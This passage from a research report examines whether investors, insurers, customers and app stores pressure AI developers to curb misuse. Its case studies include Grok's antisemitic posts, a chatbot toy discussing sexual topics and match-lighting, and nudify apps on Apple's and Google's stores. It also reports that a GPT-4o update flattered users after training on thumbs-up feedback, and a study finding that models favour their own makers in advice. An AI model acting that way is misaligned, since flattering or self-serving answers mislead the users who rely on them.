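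Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic's listing document warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company takes 93 pages to describe its risks, compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic also tells investors that it would suffer if bad actors caused damage with its models or if its safeguards failed to stop them. This is an example of financial materiality, since the document considers injuries to victims because they could hurt the company.

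### Share prices after AI failures

If investors punish misuse directly, a company's shares should fall when news of the misuse comes out. Studies so far mostly concern malfunctions. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures led to larger losses than earlier ones. Accuracy failures led to the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

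That order is roughly what the research on banks would predict, because most customers learn more about their own next purchase from a wrong answer than from unfair treatment of a minority. But Song and colleagues sorted the events by type of failure, not by who was hurt, so the match is only suggestive. A service failure also differs from misuse, in which the service works well for a criminal.

Results like these are fragile. News of an incident makes a share price swing more widely than usual, so a researcher who compares the fall with ordinary days will mistake some noise for a reaction. Incidents that cluster in time also share the same market shocks, so 120 events may provide much less information than 120 independent ones would. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, which covers 2012 to 2022, corrected for both problems and, unlike earlier work, found no statistically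 significant loss across the market. Cyber incidents closely resemble AI misuse, since in both a criminal uses somebody's technology against other people.

Estimates from small samples can be even more misleading. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) estimates an average short-term loss of 21%, based on only five firms. It also associates AI incidents with weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy, so some of these firms may already have been in trouble.

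Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), as reported by Allmendinger and colleagues, found in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk. A charitable interpretation is that investors had already lowered the share price, so the company was penalized before the incident. But if the warning was vague and nobody acted on it, it may have given the company some protection at almost no cost.

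Investors may also demand a higher return for risk before anything goes wrong. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) compared companies by their ESG scores (ratings of environmental, social and governance conduct). In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the shares of low-scoring companies did 4 percentage points worse than those of high-scoring ones. The difference came from the social part of the score, especially data protection. The study left out technology firms, so it covers companies that use AI, not those that make it. The data at risk also belong largely to people who already deal with the firm.

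Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to track news about four kinds of AI risk, including malicious use, and tested whether shares sensitive to each kind earn different returns. Sensitivity to news about malicious use had no reliable effect. Only the factor labelled misinformation mattered, and its peaks came mainly from policy news such as the passage of the EU AI Act, so investors were probably reacting to regulation.

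Shen's null result suggests that, through 2025, investors did not yet expect misuse to cost many companies money at once. It doesn't show that investors ignore misuse. An investor with a broad portfolio can offset a scandal at one company with gains elsewhere, so under standard theory such a risk earns no extra return, even if that company's shares collapse.

### When insurance lowers risk and when it only moves it

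By itself, insurance moves a loss from one party to another. It can also increase the risk, because a company that expects reimbursement has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance lowers total harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers can charge careless firms more, make them bear part of every loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover those that lack certain safeguards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this business, and so has an interest in the answer.

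Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm for which courts would hold it liable. For $30 million a year it could halve that chance. The safeguards would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so they are worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, and on its own books the safeguards save only $5 million. It doesn't buy them. (Trout's term for a firm that can't pay what it might owe is judgment-proof.)

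Suppose an insurer covers the full $10 billion and can check whether the safeguards are in place. Ignoring its overheads, it charges $100 million without them and $50 million with them, so the developer buys the safeguards and saves $20 million after paying for them. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same price either way. Being careful then saves the developer nothing, whereas it would save $5 million without insurance, so insurance has made things slightly worse.

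A developer that expects to lose $10 million a year without insurance would not volunteer to pay at least $50 million for full cover. This is partly why Trout thinks insurance could improve safety at the leading AI developers only if governments require it. The mandate would cover catastrophes but not routine losses. It would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, because competing insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to treat safety as a box-ticking exercise. It would also forbid developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries.

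Trout sees the most promise for insurance where an accident is catastrophic and hurts people other than the firm's customers, because firms already have a reason to avoid harming their customers. A pathogen built with a model's help would qualify. Trout's mandate would leave out most fraud and faked sexual images because each loss is small.

The example also assumes that courts make the developer pay. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder legally owes, so if the victim of a cloned voice can't recover anything from the company that made the cloning tool, the insurer never receives a claim and has no reason to charge a careless toolmaker more. Insurers are also wary of deliberate harm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the absence of an intentional act among six criteria for an insurable risk. In misuse, the user intends the harm and the policyholder doesn't, so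 it is debatable whether a given policy should pay.

### What insurers have done so far

In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that most of the US insurance industry uses, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers drop coverage for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from ordinary business policies. The broadest, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower version removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to products and completed work.

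Some insurers wrote their own AI exclusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) names W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, and reports that US regulators had approved over 80% of such forms. AIG, Great American and Berkley asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. In October 2026 AIG and Chubb had the option to use Verisk's forms, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

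Few insurers have put an explicit price on AI risk. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which protects against malfunction but is of little use to a victim of fraud. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover and that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns that the global insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Vesti.bg's *Спешен въпрос за 2 трилиона долара и края на света*. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it, and insurers can't have priced risks they haven't noticed.

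Insurance depends on losses being largely independent, so insurers fear a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once, though an Aon executive quoted by AI Central thought they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI losses could build up across different kinds of policy.

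Exclusions have a mixed effect on safety. A company without cover pays for its own mistakes, which removes moral hazard. But an insurer that excludes AI stops inspecting it and learning about it, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats exclusion as leaving the market with no clear way to return. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy the missing cover separately, which might force insurers to set a price for it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, acts for buyers. It called exclusions a "backward step" and promised to steer clients away from insurers that impose them.

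Insurers that do write specialist policies often test the model first, which serves as a kind of audit. David Sacks, an investor who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could in some circumstances refuse to protect executives from personal liability if their company had reported a safety problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement. This might push executives to fix problems, but it might also discourage them from putting problems in writing.

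### The reply that liability changes everything

A defender of market discipline could accept nearly all of this but argue that investors neglect outsiders because outsiders seldom have a legal claim, and that investors will take notice once harming outsiders costs companies money. The pollution studies support this, since shareholders lost roughly what the law made polluters pay. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the filings and want public authorities to turn harm to others into a financial risk. Some authorities can already do this through fines. The British regulator Ofcom can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, and the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% for prohibited practices.

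This reply seems right, and it means investors and insurers can do more to limit misuse than the share-price studies suggest. They act on expected costs, so they can put pressure on a developer years before a court rules. Liability costs may also be getting closer. Moody's analysts think AI companies may get less protection from liability than platforms do, because they contribute to the content themselves.

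Under this reply, the pressure still starts with the law, which some victims can use much more easily than others. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results falsely reported that the state was suing the firm. Wolf River was a third party, but it knew whose product had harmed it. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when staff approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. Google's shareholders can read Wolf River's complaint and estimate what it might cost. To estimate what the Arup fraud might cost an AI developer, investors would need to know which tool the criminals used and expect a court to hold its maker liable.

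## Customers, users and business partners

A customer who objects to something a developer has done can leave or complain. Leaving reduces the developer's revenue but doesn't explain the objection. A complaint identifies the fault but doesn't directly reduce revenue, so it works only if the developer listens or expects the customer to leave next. Leaving is easy with chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 chatbot users and found that only 17.6% relied on a single service. The others could drop one service without having to learn a new one, or keep their subscription and use it a bit less, which the developer might hardly notice.

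Some customers will ask a chatbot whether to leave the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how models discuss controversies and found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treat their own makers more favourably than other companies. It found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. In one example, a user shared a blog post about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and the model advised changing nothing significant. It is unclear how many customers stay with a company because of such answers.

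### Customers who want the harmful capability

Some customers are endangered by a capability and want the developer to fix it, while others want the capability and will resist the fix. A scammer who pays for a voice-cloning tool may well cancel if a new filter stops him from defrauding pensioners, but he is unlikely to tell the developer why. Managers would then see only that subscriptions fell after a safety update.

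In the invented example of the image tool, the threshold is 7,000 protesters because it takes 6,000 to cover the cost of the repair and 1,000 to offset the misusers. Each misuser who leaves after the repair cancels out one protester who would have left without it. With 5,000 misusers, the threshold would be 11,000 protesters.

It is unclear how much developers earn from misusers. Some misusers use free accounts or stolen cards, so the developer loses little by expelling them. The financial incentive to keep misusers should be strong for an app whose main appeal is undressing photographs, and weak for a general assistant if only a small share of its subscribers are criminals.

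### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Users could notice the fault in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for themselves, so their complaints had an unusually good chance of working. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours, so the fault lasted about five days in all.

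But users had also helped to cause the flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company thinks this change, together with others, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were good, and made it less flattering after users complained.

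In August 2025 users pushed in the other direction. OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back after 72 hours of protest, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*. The restored model was not the April version, but critics considered the ordinary GPT-4o especially flattering too, and several lawsuits allege that it reinforced the delusions of users who later died. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a large online forum, found that emotional engagement with the chatbot figured in at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 (30.5%), although such engagement makes up only about 1.8% of ChatGPT use. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as something like a companion, and about 13% described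 depending on it for work.

People who post in protest are not typical users, and these people wanted a trait that might hurt them rather than one that would help them hurt others. Still, a small group that had lost something it valued got OpenAI to reverse a decision in three days, faster than complaints about flattery had worked in April. Misusers could hardly campaign this way in public, but they can move to another service or keep using an older version through the programming interface. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that some GPT-4o users also discussed these options.

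### The US government as a buyer of Grok

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, so an agency that declines to buy a product is acting as a customer. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made conspiratorial remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI later apologised. Most of the people Grok insulted had no dealings with xAI, but the US government was about to become one of its largest customers.

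The posts did not deter the Defense Department from contracting with xAI, which announced a deal worth up to $200 million on July 14, days after the posts (Mathews, 2025). xAI also announced that it was on the purchasing schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that buys technology for the rest of the government.

The GSA dropped its plan for a separate agreement to offer Grok across the government. Two people told Wired they believed the antisemitic posts were the reason, according to FedScoop. An employee recalled that staff answered "Do you not read a newspaper?" when managers were still asking about progress on Grok a week after the posts, according to Technology Magazine's *Revealed*.

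The exclusion lasted less than three months. The White House told the GSA to bring Grok back "ASAP", as Landymore reported in *White House Orders Government Workers to Deploy Elon Musk’s “MechaHitler” AI*. On September 25 the GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for $0.42 per organisation until March 2027. OpenAI was charging $1 a year for ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

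Even this short exclusion may have had little to do with antisemitism. President Trump and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had quarrelled publicly in June, and Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, saw the September agreement as a sign of warmer relations. The GSA said it timed approvals according to each provider's readiness and the agency's own standards. If politics explains both the exclusion and the return, no federal buyer punished xAI for what Grok wrote. The staff's dismay seems real, but they could be overruled.

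### A teddy bear and its supplier

OpenAI put pressure on one of its customers, FoloToy, a toy maker based in Singapore that paid for access to OpenAI's models to power a talking teddy bear called Kumma. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma had discussed sexual fetishes in detail with the group's testers and told them how to light matches. Parents who buy such a toy have every reason to care about this, but few would ever overhear such a conversation, so the consumer group found the problem for them.

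OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear. By the end of the month it had announced a week-long safety review and resumed sales. Its website now let owners choose between two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Neither company answered when Landymore asked, for *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access.

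It is unclear whether FoloToy ever regained access to OpenAI's models. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy remained cut off, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. It may have been advertising a model it did not have. In *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore suggests that it could also have opened a new account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

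Opening a new account would not have been hard. PIRG signed up as a developer with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for children. PIRG built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes on each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than two dozen toys whose sellers claimed to use leading AI models. FoloToy also had other models to use. Owners could already run Kumma on one from the French company Mistral, and in PIRG's tests that version explained where to find knives and pills.

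Still, when PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained matches or fetishes. FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that it chose to pause sales and that no regulator required it to. Two US senators put questions to the company on December 16 and again in February 2026, but sales had resumed by then. FoloToy is therefore one of the clearer examples of market feedback. Nobody had used the bear to harm others, though. The children at risk were in the families who bought it, so FoloToy's customers had reason to want the fault fixed.

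### What Anthropic's limits on military use cost it

A developer that refuses a capability can end up in a dispute with a customer who wants it, as Anthropic did with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It would not have called either use misuse, and it argued that private vendors should not decide how the military uses what it buys.

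On February 26, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused to give way. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and said no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic lost the contract, and OpenAI made a Pentagon deal of similar size.

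Only part of this was market feedback. A customer who wants what a supplier won't provide can buy elsewhere, but cannot normally order thousands of other companies to stop buying too. Judge Rita Lin made the same distinction when she ruled on August 27 that the government's measures were unlawful retaliation. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she accepted that the department was free to choose its vendors but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless". On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department may keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work, but that the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from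 the rest of the government.

The order to other companies threatened Anthropic far more than the lost contract did. Its finance chief told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work alone were at risk, and that the government's actions could cost "multiple billions" across the business, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a judge for urgent help. Its lawyer said that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing, and that a financial firm had paused negotiations, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports.

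### What it gained from consumers

Consumers reacted within a day. On Saturday, February 28, Claude became the most downloaded app in the US, up from 124th a month earlier. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% that Saturday from the day before. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775%.

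Usage changed much less. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday, but the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. The weekly comparison is better because many people use these tools less at weekends. ChatGPT's worldwide mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's. The uninstall figures look dramatic partly because few people delete the app on an ordinary day.

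The boycotters' complaints may still have had some effect. On March 3 Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was renegotiating the Pentagon deal. The campaign began before the deal. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, organisers first urged people to cancel because of political donations by OpenAI's leadership and the company's government contracts.

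Claude's growth lasted beyond the weekend. Indagari, a firm that analyses card payments by about 28 million US consumers, found record numbers of new Claude subscribers between January and February, mostly on the $20-a-month plan. By June, Claude had 75% more paying consumers than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

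By a rough calculation, consumers could plausibly have made up for the $200 million contract. A subscriber on the $20 plan pays $240 a year, so replacing the full contract would take about 830,000 people who each stay for a year, ignoring the cost of serving them. Anthropic reported more than a million sign-ups a day in early March, as 9to5Google noted. One month at that rate would be enough if about 3% of the newcomers paid and stayed for a year. Replacing $2 billion, the low end of "multiple billions", would take more than 8 million subscribers. Estimates of all Claude's consumer users at the time, including those on the free plan, ran from 18 to 30 million.

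### Did the boycott cause the growth?

Some observers take the surge as proof that restraint is good for business. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the alignment Anthropic claims between its mission and its market "may be more real" than critics had assumed. The timing supports this, as TechCrunch's *Claude subscriptions are rising* reports that new subscriptions rose most sharply between the first press reports of the quarrel in late January and Amodei's statement on February 26.

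There are other possible explanations from the same weeks. Anthropic ran popular Super Bowl advertisements mocking ChatGPT's decision to show adverts, and in January it released new tools for programmers and office workers. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept adding paying subscribers rapidly. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed US subscribers over a longer period, from December 31, 2025, to June 30, 2026. Of those who paid only for ChatGPT at the start, 80.4% still subscribed to it six months later, compared with 72.5% of those who also paid for Claude. Nearly a quarter of the people paying for both ended up paying only for Claude, and 5% only for ChatGPT. Some of them may have left in protest, but the data doesn't distinguish them from people who left for other reasons, such as finding Claude better at writing code.

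Even if the protest was sincere, it would not show that customers punish developers for harm to strangers. One of the two uses Anthropic refused was surveillance of Americans, and the Americans who downloaded Claude may have been thinking of their own privacy. The refusal of autonomous weapons is a better test of concern for others, but the dispute also let people take sides for or against the president. The dispute was easy to understand, it involved two named rivals, and switching cost almost nothing. A developer that quietly blocks voice-cloning fraud gives customers no such story. Consumers can probably reward conspicuous restraint, at least for a while, but the episode is weak evidence of whether they would reward the routine work that prevents most misuse.

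### What buyers pay for

Little direct evidence shows that companies choose AI suppliers by their safety record. Business customers' reactions to Anthropic's blacklisting suggest that many think first of their own risk. More than 100 had doubts about a supplier whose restraint had got it into trouble, even though that restraint did them no harm. Microsoft, which had built Anthropic's models into services for the Pentagon, supported Anthropic in court, but its argument was that the order created urgent compliance costs for contractors, S&P Global reports. Some buyers even see a safeguard as a defect. The appeals court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by its contract.

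Buyers who want to compare suppliers on safety often depend on what the suppliers report about themselves. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) studied such self-reports in public purchasing and asked vendors, among other things, how a required factsheet affected their decision to bid. A city that demands more information may get fewer bids, so even a conscientious buyer has a reason to limit what it asks for.

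The view that buyers reward safety is most convincing when safety means protecting the buyer. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) measured how much people value such protection with an experiment in which they chose between subscription plans with randomly varied features and prices. Based on their choices, they would pay an estimated $11.20 a month to keep humans from reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices.

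The $11.20 figure weakens the hope that customers will press developers to stop misuse. Honest customers would pay that much, more than half the price of a standard subscription, to avoid human review, which is one of the ways a provider can investigate a suspected scammer. They have good reasons, since most of them only want to protect their privacy. But a developer that competes for them by promising that no employee will ever read a conversation would find it harder to check whether its automatic filters had flagged a scammer or a novelist writing about one.

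## App stores, payment companies and model hosts

People who pay for an app that makes fake nude images from photographs are unlikely to complain about what it does. If any business presses the developer to stop, it will probably be an intermediary such as an app store or a card network. Apple and Google run the stores where most phone owners get their apps, and Visa and Mastercard carry most card payments outside China. People who want an open-weight image model mostly look for it on a few well-known sites.

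There are far more developers, and they are scattered. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched the two stores for "face swap" (putting one person's face on another's body) and found 420 apps. Of the 70 Android apps they tested, more came from India and China than from anywhere else, and only three came from the US. A prosecutor would have to pursue such developers one at a time, often abroad, but Google can remove an app wherever its developer lives.

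Nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude, are the best test of this power so far. Both stores ban such apps but have carried many of them.

### What each intermediary can cut off

An app store reviews each app before listing it, ranks the search results, sells advertisements above them and handles payments inside the app. Apple and Google keep up to 30% of those payments. When a store removes an app, new users can't find it there, but existing users may be able to keep using it. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026) describes a mother in Pennsylvania who installed an app called Movely while preparing information for other parents. It still worked on her phone after it disappeared from Apple's store, and her paid subscription continued.

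A website that takes cards needs a processor, the company that connects a merchant to the card networks. The networks write rules for processors and their banks, which pass them on to merchants by contract. Mastercard's rules forbid illegal transactions and any that Mastercard thinks could damage its good name. A processor that ignores the rules risks its own business, so it has good reason to drop a small site that embarrasses it. The site stays online but has to find another way to charge.

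A model host stores weights for other people to download. To make fake images of a particular person, users typically download a small add-on file that someone has trained on a few dozen photographs of that person. The file lets a general image model draw the person's face. The host can delete the file from its site but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it.

The company that supplies the underlying model is an intermediary too, because many small apps have no model of their own. In April 2026, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, tested an iPhone app called Uncensored AI. The app sent its image requests to xAI and edited a picture of a clothed woman to remove her top. xAI's own Grok app refused such requests in the same tests, so xAI had apparently blocked them there but not for every outside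 developer. Uncensored AI's developer said he'd had "no idea" that Grok could do this, and tightened his filter. xAI did not reply.

### The rules, and how a store finds a breach

Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026, quotes the rules then in force. Google banned apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". Apple banned overtly sexual material and anything "just plain creepy". Google's wording is narrow, since a developer can avoid making such a claim.

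Daffalla and colleagues tested whether 155 face-swap apps would put a clothed person's face on a nude body. They used four pairs of AI-generated pictures that varied in sex and skin tone. All four swaps worked in 109 of the apps (70%), while 30 apps blocked every swap. The other 16 blocked some swaps and allowed others, and half of those allowed only the pictures of people with darker skin. None of the 155 store listings mentioned making nudes.

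A reviewer who reads the listing will therefore miss the problem. One who opens the app without paying may miss it too, because 56% of the unsafe apps charged for face swapping, compared with 30% of the safe ones. But the unsafe apps charged only $5.47 on average, and the test needs only two pictures. Three academics checked 155 apps this way, so Apple and Google could surely check all of them. The companies don't seem to concentrate on the biggest apps either, since popular apps were no more likely than obscure ones to have a working filter. Reface, which has more than 100 million Android installations, failed the test with the darker-skinned man.

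The wording of the rules may matter. The unsafe share was 80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because Google required apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, while Apple had no such specific rule. Other differences between the stores could also explain the gap, and the share on Google's store was still high despite its rule.

Sometimes the evidence that an app breaks an app store's rules is on another company's site. In 2024 Context's *Deepfake porn tools bypass safeguards to hide in Apple app store* found four apps that their developers presented to Apple as photo editors but advertised on Facebook and Instagram for removing women's clothes. Apple took the apps down when the reporters contacted it.

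### What came before each removal

Most of the removals on record followed a complaint from outside, usually with a list of apps attached.

| When | What came first | Apple removed | Google removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Findings from the Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | 28 apps, by its own count | 31 apps |
| April 2026 | Findings from the Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg | 15 | 7 |
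| July 2026 | Letters from San Francisco's city attorney about 13 apps | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| By September 28, 2026 | Unclear | 25 | 6 |

In April the Tech Transparency Project showed that the stores were helping people find the apps. Its researchers used new accounts to search for seven terms, such as "undress" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each. They found that 18 of 46 apps on Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google's could undress a woman or put her in minimal clothing. Autocomplete suggested further searches that led to more such apps. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for such an app. Apple sells those advertisements, and one of them was for Movely.

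The April removals are a fairly clear example of companies responding to pressure from outside government, since they followed questions from a campaign group and a news agency. The January removals are a less clear example, because regulators were already investigating Grok and three US senators had asked both companies to remove the Grok and X apps. The companies did not remove those two apps.

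Legal pressure prompted the July removals. City attorney David Chiu argued that the two companies were "aiding and abetting" sales of illegal deepfake pornography, because they hosted the apps, handled the payments and kept a share, according to TechSpot. The Indian Express' *AI ‘nudify’ apps spark legal action against Apple, Google in US* reports that his letters gave the companies 28 days to respond and threatened civil penalties. Google suspended all five apps it hosted. Apple removed three of its eight and told the developers of four others to fix theirs or face removal.

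Chiu's letters also said that the companies had been on notice for nearly a year. California's law applies to those who *knowingly* help to create such images, and a store can hardly claim ignorance about an app after receiving a letter that names it. The same law may give stores a small reason not to look closely for such apps before a letter arrives.

The stores do seem to find some apps themselves. Google says it has suspended hundreds. The 31 apps in the last row were gone about two weeks before the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple to comment on its next report, so that request can't have prompted their removal. But new apps kept arriving. iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it* reports that Apple had to pull two more, Kromix and MaskAI, in August, a month after the letters.

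### Four accounts for a 13-year-old

In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) examined which apps a child could download. The researchers set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy, with parental controls on for one account of each type. They searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps from each search, using AI-generated images of fictional women. Both stores blocked the most obvious searches, such as "nudify" and "undress", but not "face swap" or "AI photo editor".

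EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the four accounts reached 135 different apps that met the group's definition. On Apple's store, the account with parental controls reached 24 apps and the one without reached 61. On Google's, the figures were 51 and 47. Google's controls evidently made no difference. Apple's reduced the number, though 24 apps is still a lot for a supervised 13-year-old.

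The controls failed mainly because of the age ratings. Both stores calculate ratings from what developers say about their own apps, and one face-swap app rated for ages four and over could make nudes. The researchers played the parent and approved any app with a suitable rating, as a real parent might. The study doesn't show how many teenagers use these apps.

According to the analytics firm AppMagic, the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These are the study's most widely repeated figures, but they cover everything the apps do, as Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026) points out, and some of the apps are ordinary photo and video editors. The study's definition of a nudify app also includes apps that can only put a person in a bikini or lingerie. Apple objects to calling those nudify apps, and the group did not say how many of the 135 could produce full nudity.

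A few very popular photo editors probably account for most of the October revenue, because the October searches included general terms such as "AI photo editor". The January study found 64 different apps under a similarly broad definition, with lifetime revenue of $117 million, or less than $2 million each. The October apps average about $29 million each, and nudify apps can't have become 16 times as lucrative in nine months.

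The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue, although *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner, says that Apple and Google earned it. If the figure represents what users paid, and the stores kept between 15% and 30%, their share was between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion, mostly from ordinary photo editing.

### Apple's new rule and the apps with hidden features

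On October 16, three days after the group asked for comment, Apple changed its guidelines. They now prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and, in wording quoted by the Tech Transparency Project, restrict "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". According to EconoTimes, apps must also prevent and remove such imagery. Sherman dismisses the change because the old rules already covered nudify apps, which is true of the blatant ones. The new rule could do more about ordinary editing apps, whose developers had no specific duty to filter out such imagery, but only if Apple tests for a filter.

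A filter requirement does little to stop developers who set out to deceive reviewers. On November 2, WIRED published research by the European nonprofit AI Forensics on a network of such developers. IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes one app, Viefur, that appeared to dress pets in human clothes but under certain conditions loaded a hidden page for making sexual deepfakes, some of them violent. What a user saw depended on location, language and a device identifier. One trigger seems to have been installing the app through an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, so a reviewer who installed it directly would have found a pet-photo editor.

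The network comprised more than 400 apps and websites in total. AI Forensics found 27 of the apps live on Google Play in September, with just over 350,000 downloads. Google had removed most of them before WIRED called. Apple removed 19 after WIRED called and said that the apps had changed after passing review. Both stores had processed the payments. Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages, which gives some indication of how much the operation relied on advertising.

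### Civitai and its card processor

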